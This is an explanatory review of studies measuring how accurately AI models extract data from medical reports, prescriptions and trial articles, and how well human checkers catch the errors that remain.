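*MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models extract laboratory results from Chinese medical reports. The researchers, who work at the technology company Baidu, collected 1,925 photographs, screenshots and electronic documents that patients had uploaded to an online medical service. For each laboratory report, the models had to list every test with its value, unit and reference range, and indicate whether the result was abnormal.

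The score for each field is its recall, the share of entries in the answer key that the model got right. A model gets credit for a test only if it names the test correctly. It can't raise its score by adding rows, because the program reads only as many rows as the answer key contains.

The researchers tested nine vision-language models twice, first with the image alone and then with text from recognition software as well. These are the averages of the nine:

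| Field | Image alone | Image and recognised text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test name | 86.5% | 93.9% | 7.4 |
| Value | 68.4% | 82.8% | 14.4 |
| Unit | 74.6% | 86.2% | 11.6 |
| Reference range | 71.6% | 86.6% | 15.0 |
| Abnormal or not | 64.8% | 77.3% | 12.5 |

When models were given only the image, recall was 18 points lower for values than for test names, so the average model found the test but gave the wrong value or none for at least 18 tests in 100. The score treats misread digits, values from a neighbouring row and blanks alike, so it doesn't measure how many of these errors were structural.

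Supplying the text cut the number of missed values by almost half, which suggests that many of the errors occurred because the models failed to recognize the characters. Some language models given only the text did even better. DeepSeek-V3 got 88.8% of the values right, slightly more than any model given both text and image.

Models scored lowest on the abnormality field. They had to determine abnormality by comparing the value with the reference range, so an error in either could make the answer wrong. A model can also copy both correctly and then compare them incorrectly.

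Shang and colleagues inspected the answers that models gave from images alone and found three recurring problems. The models misread small print in values and units, missed signs of an abnormal result that were faint or far from the value, and lost the alignment in nested tables and multi-column reports. Shang and colleagues don't say how common each problem was.

A report with several columns is easy to misread because it often prints two lists of tests side by side to save paper:

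| Test | Result | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | 24 | Creatinine | 1.0 |
| AST | 31 | Urea nitrogen | 15 |
| Bilirubin | 0.8 | Uric acid | 5.9 |

A reader has to treat this as two tables. A model that reads it as one table, with a column of names and a column of results, might pair bilirubin with 1.0, a normal bilirubin level.

### Gaps in the test and newer results

The five fields that MedRepBench scores don't include the date, so a model could make the error in the creatinine example throughout the collection and still get full marks.

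The answer key may also contain structural misreadings. Shang and colleagues produced it by running recognition software on the reports and having another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the text into fields. People then checked 200 of the reports and agreed with over 97% of the fields. The errors were mainly misaligned fields in nested tables and misread handwriting. The researchers corrected every error they found, but the unchecked reports probably contain similar ones. If the text supplied to the models came from the same recognition software, some of the software's mistakes would be in both the text and the key, and the gain from supplying text would look larger than it was.

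However, the researchers removed blurred, cut-off and low-resolution images, so a clinic that accepts any photo its patients send would probably get worse results.

The scores are now mostly out of date. The study covers only open models, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4, not GPT, Gemini or Claude. When Shang and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for each correct field, its average recall from images rose from 73.3% to 79.5%, slightly above the best of the larger models.

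Some newer scores reported under the name MedRepBench can't be compared with the original recall figures. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) turns the benchmark into a different task, in which a model sees a report, a question and a possible answer and decides whether the answer is safe.

A better guide to more recent models is the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* by Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Google. They had models extract each test's name, result, unit, specimen, method and collection time from four sets of laboratory reports. These are the F1 scores of two of Google's general models:

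| Set of reports | Number of reports | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal set | 170 | 92 | 93 |
| Second internal set | 702 | 74 | 90 |
| Synthetic reports in US layouts | 56 | 82 | 81 |
| Public set | 14 | 89 | 90 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro did well, though even with scores of 90 or above, some fields are missing or wrong. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

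The synthetic reports were the hardest set for Gemini 3.0 Pro and for the small medical model, MedGemma 1.5, which scored 64 on them. This is surprising because software generated the reports as clean, legible PDFs. The layouts may have been harder, or the models may have had trouble producing the required output. Sellergren and colleagues note that changing the prompt sometimes had a large effect on scores.

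This test includes the collection time, so a model that swaps two dates would lose points. But each set has only one combined score, so readers can't tell how often models swapped dates.

### Errors passed on from text recognition

MedRepBench makes a good case for running text-recognition software first. The drawback is that the language model then receives only the text, with no information about how the page looked.

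In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement on 100 pathology reports of patients with colorectal cancer. Llama 3.1, an open model, had to find each tumour's stage and the number of lymph nodes examined and affected. These reports are mostly prose rather than tables, but the numbers go through the same steps.

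In four cases, poor scans or handwriting led the recognition software to store the wrong characters. One report gave the affected lymph nodes in Roman numerals, as "I/IV". The software turned this into "1/9", and the model repeated it. If the entry meant one affected node out of four, the error lowered the share from 25% to 11%, which makes the cancer look less advanced.

In another case, the software read "MA" as "M1", the code for a cancer that has spread to distant organs. It also read "N1", the code for a cancer that has reached nearby lymph nodes, as "N:", so the stage was lost.

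These are character errors that the model copied exactly from the text it was given, so telling it to be more careful wouldn't have helped. A second model given the same text would probably have repeated them. To find such errors, a person or program has to check the text against the image.

Wiest and colleagues tried different recognition software, and overall accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. Most of that gain came from the code for distant spread, where accuracy rose from 82% to 88%. The improvement was small partly because recognition caused only some of the errors. Others came from contradictions within reports and mistakes in the answer key. Correcting the key had raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for the field recording whether the edge of the removed tissue was free of cancer.

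### RxScribe Bench: handwritten prescriptions

Many prescriptions are also tables, with a row for each drug and columns for how often and how long to take it. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Each model read every prescription three times, given only the image and a list of fields to fill in. Newer versions of all four models have since come out.

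| Model | Medicine table | Rest of the sheet | Gap in points | Invented drugs and wrong ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 77.8% | 20.0 | 600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 78.9% | 23.9 | 530 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 78.9% | 29.4 | 446 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 75.6% | 28.5 | 549 |

All four scored much lower on the medicine table than on the rest of the sheet, which includes diagnoses, symptoms and the clinic's details. However, the scoring was stricter for medicines. A slightly misspelled diagnosis earns most of the credit, while a nearly correct entry in the medicine table earns none. Somil and colleagues say the stricter scoring explains at least as much of the gap as reading accuracy does. If they are right, poorer reading accounts for at most 10 to 15 points of the 20-to-29-point gap.

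The last column includes both drugs that the model added to the list and wrong active ingredients for drugs that were on it. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model has to supply the active ingredients itself. A wrong ingredient is therefore often due to the model lacking information about the brand rather than misreading the page.

Somil and colleagues don't publish separate counts, but they say that wrong ingredients were more common than invented drugs. The four models made 2,125 errors of these two kinds in 2,400 runs, so fewer than 1,063 were invented drugs, or less than one for every two runs. The true number could be far lower. But even a low rate would be a serious problem for a pharmacy, because an invented drug looks like any other row.

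### Bad handwriting or the wrong row?

The RxScribe data allow an estimate of how much handwriting contributes to the models' errors. Two people independently transcribed each prescription and marked which fields were clear and which were partly legible or blurred. The models earned 46% to 51% of the available credit on the less legible fields and 64% to 70% on the clear ones.

The models scored lower on bad handwriting, but only 1,740 fields were hard to read, compared with 19,665 that people could read easily. By these figures, the easily read fields accounted for 87% to 89% of the credit each model lost.

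The models left 11% to 14% of the clear fields blank, which accounted for 30% to 39% of the credit they lost on those fields. Wrong or partly wrong answers accounted for the rest.

The published scores don't show how many of those answers came from the wrong row. The scoring program pairs the model's rows with the correct ones by drug name, then compares the cells. If a model assigns one drug's schedule to another, the program marks the cell wrong, just as it would if the model had misread the handwriting. The program also deducts points when a model merges two drugs into one, but Somil and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

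Some evidence on row errors comes from a much smaller system that runs on the user's own device. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes how the system checks the numbers in the model's answer against the recognised text. The developers limited this check to the line for the drug in question, which they say removed the cause of most dosing errors. Most of this system's dosing errors therefore seem to have come from numbers elsewhere on the page, at least for drugs that it had identified correctly. Three of 51 such drugs still had a dosing error after the change.

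The old version of the software found none of the 45 handwritten medicines in the test, and the new one found 20. Much of the improvement in reading came from a simple change in how the software rotated the pieces of the image before reading them. The developers also replaced the language model, so the increase from 0 to 20 has several causes.

The same kind of check would help with larger models. Nandula's test on company filings showed that a number can appear in a genuine quote and still be the wrong answer. Prescriptions are easier to check because the drug and its dose often share a line, so a program can require both to come from the same line.

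A model can also guard against errors by leaving doubtful fields blank, but models that attempted more of the hard fields also tended to fill in fields that were empty on the page. Claude Opus 5 attempted 80% of the hard fields and filled in 21% of the empty ones, while GPT-5.6 attempted 78% and filled in 7%. A made-up allergy or diagnosis can do more harm than a blank, because a pharmacist can at least see from a blank that something is missing.

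### Printed eye reports without a single wrong value

Results can be much better than this. In *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?*, Zaidi, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract measurements from 20 eye-test reports. With a detailed written prompt, it extracted all 684 values correctly in each of five repetitions. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so this didn't require the latest technology.

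A trained research assistant did worse at first, transcribing 95% to 100% correctly, depending on the type of report, before two colleagues checked the work. The assistant took 57 seconds per report on average and the model took about five, though the model's time doesn't include any checking.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers left out scans and handwriting and used 20 PDFs from which software could copy the text directly, so no recognition step could introduce wrong characters. The reports were of only four types, and the prompt for each type named the measurements to extract and asked for them one eye at a time.

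Twenty reports are also too few to show that errors are rare. If one report in ten led to a mistake, a set of 20 would still contain no mistakes 12% of the time.

The researchers also tried a short prompt with an output schema on the same text. Every output had the correct format, but some values were wrong. On one report type, the model sometimes swapped the left and right eyes' values, and accuracy was 98%. On another, it extracted some numbers incorrectly, and accuracy was 97.45%.

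These averages don't show how concentrated the errors were. For the report type with the swapped eyes, the published average and standard deviation (98.00 and 4.47) are exactly what four perfect results and one of 90% would give. The figures for the other type fit four perfect results and one of about 87%. So a typical result may have had either no errors or a whole group of them.

Doctors use measurements of each eye to decide on treatment, so swapping the left and right values can lead them to treat the healthy eye or miss a disease in the other one. A schema can require a number in the left-eye field, but it can't verify that the number came from the left eye.

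*Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (2026), a study of radiology reports, similarly found that GPT-5-mini was at least 99.0% accurate on every task when it had to answer in a fixed format, and that the older o1-mini was at least 97.7% accurate. The tasks included finding the largest lung nodule and the lowest bone-density score. Weaker models made more errors, even with clean text. In 75 cases on a single task, a Llama model assumed measurements that weren't in the report.

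### Why the eye reports went well and the prescriptions didn't

| Documents | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed eye reports | Text stored in the PDF | 100% of values with the detailed prompt |
| Radiology reports | Report text | At least 99.0% on each task (GPT-5-mini) |
| Google's laboratory reports | Page images | F1 of 81 to 93 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| Chinese laboratory reports | Photographs, screenshots and electronic documents | 76% of values (best 2025 model, image alone) |
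| Indian prescriptions | Images of handwriting | 47% to 58% on the medicine table |

The scores measure different things and the models differ in age, so the table can't show how much each feature of a document matters. Tests that change one feature at a time are more useful for that.

Image quality is one such feature. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 pages, some of them medical records. Each page has a clean version, a version with simulated damage, and a real capture, which is either a photograph or a compressed screenshot. On average, 58 models lost 3.3 points out of 100 on the simulated damage and 11.6 on the real captures. General vision-language models lost 9.3 points on the real captures, while systems that process a page in several stages lost 14.2, which is consistent with early errors carrying through to the end.

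The best models' scores fell less, with Gemini 3.6 Flash losing only 4.2 points. These scores cover text and formulas as well as tables, but they suggest that poor photographs affect some systems much less than others.

Models differ even more in how well they handle low-resolution images. In *VAREX* (2026), reducing page images from 200 to 50 dots per inch lowered the scores of mid-sized open models by 38 to 40 points and those of Gemini models by less than 3.5. A hospital that runs a smaller model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy therefore has more reason to insist on good scans.

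Layout may explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this directly. Zaidi and colleagues had four known layouts and could write a prompt for each. Shang and colleagues' reports came from many institutions with no common format, and the models had no such prompts.

Accuracy also depends on whether the answer is printed on the page. In MedRepBench, models did worst at deciding whether a result was abnormal, and many of the serious errors in RxScribe Bench were wrong ingredients that no prescription had mentioned. A hospital could have the model copy only what is printed, then use an ordinary program to compare results with the reference range and a drug database to look up ingredients.

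Accurate text recognition solves only part of the problem, because measurements for the left and right eyes were swapped even in reports with no recognition errors. The swap was possible because the page held two sets of similar measurements. Similar pairs also made errors possible in reports with two dates and in the knee studies in which models confused the first operation with the repeat.

A swap that affects a whole column is quick to check for. In the kidney patient's report, anyone who finds 2.1 on the page and looks at the date above it will see that all three results are under the wrong dates.

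## People verifying AI extraction from clinical trials and patient charts

A systematic review gathers the published studies on a medical question and often combines their results into one estimate. Researchers copy dozens or hundreds of figures from each study into a shared table. They make mistakes, so a second person normally checks the entries or extracts everything again. Several teams have now had a language model extract the data and a person check it.

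A misplaced figure can change what a trial seems to show. Here are the results of an invented one:

| Patients in remission | Drug (60 patients) | Placebo (60 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 18 | 15 |
| Week 12 | 30 | 15 |

At week 12, patients on the drug were twice as likely to be in remission as those on the placebo. If a model swaps the two groups, the drug appears to halve the chance of remission. If it instead takes the drug's figure from week 6, which is 18, patients on the drug appear only 20% more likely to be in remission. A checker who only confirms that 18 is in the drug column will miss this second error.

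### Two teams on the same six reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, had two teams extract the same data for six ongoing systematic reviews. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted team, Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items.

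Adjudicators then compared the two teams' answers without knowing which team had produced which, and checked the published article where the answers differed. The error types and times in the table below come from a talk, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025). The other figures come from the journal article.

| | AI, checked by a person | Person, checked by a person |
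|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Misallocated data | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two teams made about equally many major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects them. The AI-assisted team made slightly fewer errors overall and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the saving varied widely. The median time fell from 184 minutes to 106 in the review of counselling to prevent heart disease, but rose from 60 to 85 in the review of nerve blocks after chest surgery.

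The difference in overall errors is less certain than it looks. The published margins of error, about 0.6 percentage points either way, are what one would get if the 9,341 items were independent. But one confusing table can cause several errors, and a single review with seven studies supplied 35% of the items. In an earlier version of the talk, Gartlehner (2024) gave interim results for two of the reviews. The AI-assisted team got 5.5% of the items wrong in one and 13.6% in the other, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human-only team, so error rates differed far more between reviews than between methods. In the second review, the AI-assisted team made fewer errors overall but more major ones, 3.9% against 3.4%.

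So a person checking Claude did about as well as a person checking another person. Neither team used independent double extraction, which Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for systematic reviews, requires for outcome data. Gartlehner cites earlier research in which 34% to 36% of extractions by one person contained errors, compared with 16% to 24% when a second person checked them and 14% to 16% when two people worked independently. These ranges come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. AI-assisted extraction still has to be tested against independent double extraction, the strictest method.

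### Errors that got past the checker

"Misallocated data" is the category closest to structural misreading, since it presumably covers values recorded under the wrong group, time or field. About 170 of these errors (1.8%) remained in the AI-assisted team's data after a person checked it, or nearly three per study. The human-only team left slightly more, so people evidently make this kind of mistake too and don't reliably catch it in each other's work.

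Gartlehner reports a pilot study in which Claude 2 found 21 minor errors in 160 items that people had extracted from ten trials. In one of them, a person had recorded the share of women in a placebo group as 39.6% instead of 60.4%. The two figures add up to 100%, so the person had apparently copied the share of men.

More than half of the AI-assisted team's errors were missing data. Even if the form has a field for the missing value, "not reported" is a believable answer, and the checker has to search the article to disprove it.

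About 4% of the entries that the AI-assisted team filled in were wrong, according to an estimate from the published figures, although the precision of 99.2% suggests that fewer than 1% were. The published accuracy, recall and precision together imply that the researchers counted only about 0.6% of all items as false positives, but 3.3% of all items contained misallocated, miscalculated or fabricated data. Most of these wrong values must therefore have counted as misses, which lower recall instead of precision.

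Some disagreements weren't errors. The teams gave different answers for 22.8% of the items, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the items, or about 260, the adjudicators considered neither answer wrong. In Gartlehner's example, one team extracted results for all patients assigned to a treatment, while the other extracted results for only those who followed the trial's plan. Articles often print both, and the instructions hadn't made clear which to use.

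### What the checker contributed

An error rate of 9.0% describes the data after Claude and the checker had both done their work. It isn't the share of errors that the checker overlooked. Very different combinations lead to the same result:

| Items Claude gets wrong | Share of those errors the checker fixes | Correct items the checker spoils | Wrong items at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 9% |
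| 20% | 55% | None | 9% |
| 30% | 70% | None | 9% |
| 30% | 80% | 4.3% | 9% |

In the first row, the checker contributes almost nothing, and the organisation could save the salary. In the third row, the data would be useless without the checker. Researchers need Claude's answers from before the check, as well as the final ones, to tell these cases apart.

Other studies give an idea of how many errors a checker may face. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used a commercial tool, Nested Knowledge, to repeat a finished review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. Before any correction, an average of 72.9% of the items were right, 13.4% were incorrect, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. For costs, 25.4% were incorrect. If Claude's raw output had also been wrong on 27% of the items, the checkers in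 the six reviews would have had to fix two thirds of the errors to bring the error rate down to 9%. This is only an illustration, because the tools and articles were different.

Newer models still make such errors on a single attempt. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to extract the results for 12 subgroups of patients from one cancer trial. Eight of the 12 rows contained at least one error, and two were missing. A system in which the same model proposed values and then reread the article to correct them got the whole table right. This was a single table chosen to show the system's advantage, so it can't establish a general error rate.

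The same system uses exception review. It flags values with low or medium confidence, typically no more than 10% of the total. The developers report that it flagged most of the wrong values.

The Claude versions that Gartlehner and colleagues used (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024. Better models should make fewer errors, but that could make checkers less attentive. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, posted in June 2026, is the plan for a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials in children. It contains no results, and Anthropic has already released newer models.

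In this second study, the researchers plan to compare Claude's output from before the human check with the adjudicator's answers, to test whether Claude can find its own errors. They could use the same data to count how many errors the human checker fixed, missed or introduced, although the plan doesn't list this as an outcome.

Two of the planned rules will make some structural errors hard to see. The adjudicator will examine only the items the teams disagree on, so an error that both teams make will pass as correct. And when one item depends on another, as a result depends on choosing the right outcome, the researchers won't count the dependent item as wrong if the item it depends on is wrong. This avoids counting one mistake twice, but a wrong row with five wrong values may then count as a single error.

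### Eye-surgery charts: a clinician, a model and both together

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a checker adds, because it also reports scores for the AI alone. The researchers extracted 16 facts about each of 91 patients who had received a replacement lens in a second eye operation at Columbia University's medical centre. The charts contained 5,834 documents, about 64 per patient, including scanned handwriting.

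| Method | Accuracy | Average time per chart |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 82.28% | 25.2 minutes |
| AI alone (a version of GPT-4o) | 94.25% | 80 seconds |
| Clinician with the AI's output | 97.07% | 8.8 minutes |

The AI was wrong on 5.75% of the items, and the clinician who worked with its output was wrong on 2.93%. If both figures come from the same AI output, the clinician reduced the number of errors by 49%. If some of the clinician's changes introduced new errors, the clinician must have fixed more than 49% of the AI's errors.

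| Type of information | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Errors removed, on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details, such as which eye | 96.48% | 98.90% | 69% |
| Measurements three months after surgery | 93.41% | 96.71% | 50% |
| Complications | 92.62% | 95.60% | 40% |

By this measure, the checker helped least where the AI made the most errors. It is easy to check in the surgeon's report whether the AI recorded the wrong eye, but a complication the AI missed could be in any of dozens of documents.

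A clinician who is wrong 18% of the time alone can improve the work of an AI that is wrong 6% of the time because the tasks differ. The clinician alone had to search the whole chart, while the one working with the AI got each answer with the passage it came from. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians tended to overlook complications when a patient had many visits or when the notes mentioned only a "trace" of inflammation.

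Most of the AI's errors came from misreading context. For example, it extracted the date of an operation scheduled but never performed. Chen and colleagues also warn that the tool may attribute a complication to the wrong operation if a patient had several close together. In both cases, the value is in the chart but belongs to a different event.

The researchers prevented many date errors by having the model list all the measurements with their dates, then processing that list to find the ones from three months. This method was right 93% of the time, compared with 61% when they asked the model directly for the three-month measurements. Ravnik and colleagues proposed a similar division of work for fund workbooks.

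The results may be somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 examples from patient notes written between 2018 and 2023, some of them about the same operation the test patients had. The test patients had their surgery between 2020 and 2024, so some of their notes could have been among the examples. If the clinician in the AI-assisted part of the study had already read the same charts, that would also explain part of the gain. Nobody knows whether checkers in a busy hospital would be as careful as those on a research team.

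### When the human answer is the wrong one

All these accuracy figures depend on a reference, or answer key. People usually produce it, and their errors change the model's score.

*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on German medical notes for 100 patients with prostate cancer. The model filled in 61 fields per patient, and the researchers compared its answers with a research database that nurses and doctors had completed earlier. The answers matched 83.6% of the time for the 90 patients used to develop the method and 83.8% of the time for the 10 kept for testing.

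For the 10 test patients, a medical physicist also checked the database entries against the notes and found that about 7.5% needed correction. The researchers used the corrected entries to calculate the test score. They only spot-checked the entries for the other 90 patients.

For example, the database had no date for the first assessment of how well 24 of the patients coped with daily life, so the comparison counted any date the model gave as a mismatch. When the researchers checked the notes, they found that 23 of the 24 dates were there but had not been entered in the database. The model's date was right for 14 patients and wrong for the other ten, so the gaps in the database had caused correct answers to be counted as errors and had hidden real errors among them.

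An imperfect reference can distort a model's score in either direction. If the model is right and the reference is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. If both are wrong in the same way, an error counts as correct. For a model that matches the reference on a share *m* of the items, when the reference itself is wrong on a share *r*, the true accuracy lies within these limits:

```
lowest possible accuracy  = m - r = 83.6% - 7.5% = 76.1%
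highest possible accuracy = m + r = 83.6% + 7.5% = 91.1%
```

The example assumes that the entries for the 90 patients were wrong as often as those for the 10. The lower limit applies if the model repeated every mistake in the database, and the upper limit applies if the model was right every time the database was wrong. A model that made no mistakes would score only 92.5%.

The true value is probably nearer the upper limit if the people and the model work separately, because they seldom make the same random mistake. It moves towards the lower limit when a confusing document misleads both, or when the people who made the reference had seen a model's answer first.

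Careful double extraction doesn't remove the problem. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EVISTREAMS*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on studies from published medical and dental reviews. For each of those reviews, two people had extracted the data independently and resolved their differences. The researchers then examined 1,003 discrepancies between the models and the reviews:

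| Source of the discrepancy | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference was wrong, blank or marked "not reported" by mistake | 27% |
| The reviewers had followed an unwritten convention, such as converting a dose | 24% |
| The question had two defensible answers | 11% |
| The wording differed but the meaning didn't | 6% |
| The model was wrong | 30% |
| Nobody could tell | 2% |

The reference was therefore wrong almost as often as the models were. These are shares of the discrepancies, not error rates, and Kosuri and colleagues deliberately included studies with low scores. A model also made the first classification, and an expert checked every label. If the expert tended to accept the model's suggestions, the table may understate or overstate the models' share of the errors.

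Of the 298 genuine errors that recent models made on published trials, 160 were mainly structural misreadings, involving the wrong group of patients, time point, table, column, denominator or treatment schedule. These misreadings were concentrated in articles with several treatment groups and many similar tables. Most of the other errors were missing rows or values.

Human reviewers can also miss errors when they judge AI output directly. *One note in three* (2026), which examines AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's test in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed most of the errors. But some automated checkers raise many false alarms, as several models did in Panda's accounting test, and the vendor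 has an interest in showing that its product finds more errors than people do.

### Two reviewers who see the same suggestion

Kosuri and colleagues built the EviStreams system to fit the usual practice of having two reviewers. A model first fills in the form and shows a word-for-word quote from the article beside each value. Two reviewers then separately accept or correct each entry. If they disagree, a third person decides after seeing both reviewers' answers and the model's.

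Kosuri and colleagues call this reviewer-blinded because neither reviewer sees what the other has entered. But the researchers acknowledge that both reviewers see the model's answer. Because they start from the same suggestion, the reviewers are only partly independent of each other.

Suppose a trial enrolled 64 patients in one group but analysed only 60, and the form asks for the number analysed. The model enters 64 and quotes a sentence that contains it. Both reviewers see a plausible number and a real quote, and accept the entry. The software marks the field as agreed, so the third person has no conflict to resolve. Two people working from a blank form could also both enter 64, but each would have to look for the number and choose between 64 and 60.

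If a model gets 100 fields wrong and two reviewers each catch 60 of the errors, about 16 will get past both reviewers if they miss errors independently. If the same 40 errors are hard for everyone to spot, all 40 will get past. The total would probably be closer to 40 for structural misreadings than for obvious slips, because a plausible number with a convincing quote is likely to fool both reviewers.

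The agreement between the reviewers, which the system reports with the final data, also becomes harder to interpret, because two reviewers who accept every value will agree perfectly. Kosuri and colleagues argue that their design enforces verification because no value enters the final data without human review. But requiring two people to approve a value doesn't ensure that they read the article.

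The quotes do make checking faster, and a reviewer who compares the quote with the question can catch the error in the example. The researcher who sets up the form can also add rules, such as to return the number analysed, not the number enrolled. Removing these rules, along with the hints and examples, lowered Claude's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.25 on one form about cancer tests but had little effect on most other forms. Clear rules also help reviewers, who can't correct a value if they don't know which of two numbers belongs on the form.

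People can also finish their own extraction before they see the AI's. Two reviewers did this for *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, then compared their results with Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. This order keeps the model from influencing the reviewers' first answers, but it saves no extraction time. The AI's output provides a third extraction to check against where both reviewers may have missed something.

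*Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination against infant lower respiratory tract*, a review of a vaccine against a respiratory virus, used Claude Opus 4.8 to help verify data extraction decisions against the source documents, and the human author made the final decisions. Using a model to check the extraction keeps its answers from influencing the person who extracts the data, but it only helps if the model can find errors. In the test by Stewart-Evans and colleagues, an older Claude model approved swapped rows and columns.

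A third arrangement is to have one person extract the data without the AI, have another check the AI's output, and then compare the results. The teams in the six live reviews were set up this way for research purposes, and the comparison exposed errors that each team's own checker had missed. It also left about 2,130 differences to resolve, or 34 per study. A review team can't have both the full time savings of AI and the full independence of double extraction, but it could perhaps reserve the second extraction for the figures that determine the review's conclusion.

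### From published trials to patient records

Published trial articles differ from patient charts. A trial article describes groups of patients, and editors have usually reviewed it. It has captions, labelled columns and a methods section that explains the measurements. A chart is a collection of documents that different people wrote over several years, often in a hurry. Nachbar and colleagues found notes that contradicted themselves and dates in different formats, some with only a month and a year.

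The 9.0% error rate and 41-minute saving therefore can't be applied to a hospital, but similar kinds of error probably occur there. Confusing two treatment groups in a trial is much like confusing the left and right eyes in a chart, and confusing two follow-up weeks is like confusing two visits. In the prostate cancer notes, the model often mixed up the stage doctors had estimated before surgery with the stage a laboratory determined from the removed tissue. Nachbar and colleagues class these errors as hallucinations, but the model seems to have put a real value in the wrong field.

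A wrong figure from one trial is averaged with figures from other trials, which may dilute the error, but the result can influence treatment guidelines for many patients. An error from a patient's chart affects one patient and isn't averaged with anything, so if a summary gives the wrong eye or an old creatinine value, the doctor's next decision may depend on that detail alone.

Neither chart study can show how often misread charts lead to treatment errors, because both teams extracted data for research and no doctor used the results to treat the patients. To trace a treatment error to a misread chart, an investigator would need the AI's original value, any changes a reviewer made and a record of what the doctor saw. EviStreams keeps the first two for each field of a systematic review. If a hospital's software overwrites the AI's value when a reviewer approves or corrects it, nobody can later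 tell whether the reviewer missed the AI's mistake or introduced one.

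## Experiments that plant errors for people to find

Researchers who plant errors in a dataset know how many there are, so they can calculate the detection rate, which is the share that reviewers find. Studies of finished extractions seldom allow this calculation, because errors that nobody noticed go uncounted. Other experiments use mistakes that people made by accident, or give people wrong advice and see who follows it.

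None of these experiments had people check a table that a language model had copied from an annual report or a patient's chart, so their results apply to that task only to the extent that the experimental tasks resemble it.

### Comparing typed data with the paper form

The closest match is the old office task of checking typed data against the original paper forms. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods. One group typed in 30 data sheets once. Another also compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). The third typed everything twice, and the computer flagged the differences (double entry).

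The visual checkers ended up with about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group, and weren't significantly better than the students who hadn't checked at all. Because of these errors, 66% of the visual-checking group got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how well the items of a questionnaire fit together. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

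These students were checking their own typing. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) instead planted errors in a spreadsheet and had 38 students compare it with 20 paper sheets. In a third method, reading aloud, the experimenter read out the paper sheet while the student followed on the screen.

| Method | Students | Average number of errors left in 680 entries |
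|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 |

After visual checking, 1.8% of the entries were still wrong. The researchers don't report how many errors they planted, so this figure doesn't give a detection rate. The difference between visual checking and double entry was statistically significant, but the reading-aloud group was too small to show clearly whether that method differed from the other two.

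*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 412 students and again found double entry the most accurate method. Whenever it failed, the student had made the two entries match each other but not the original sheet. Some students changed a correct value to a wrong one. If one entry is 1,260 and the other is 1,360, changing either number to match the other clears the mismatch warning. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches from the original sheet.

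Students who take part for course credit may not try very hard. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, and double data entry, studied operators at a Japanese kidney transplant registry. The operators typed in 560 forms with 104,720 fields and made 358 genuine mistakes, or about one in every 290 fields. These are the shares of those mistakes that each kind of check found:

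| Method | Check by the same operator | Check by a different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the data again | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| Reading the data aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |

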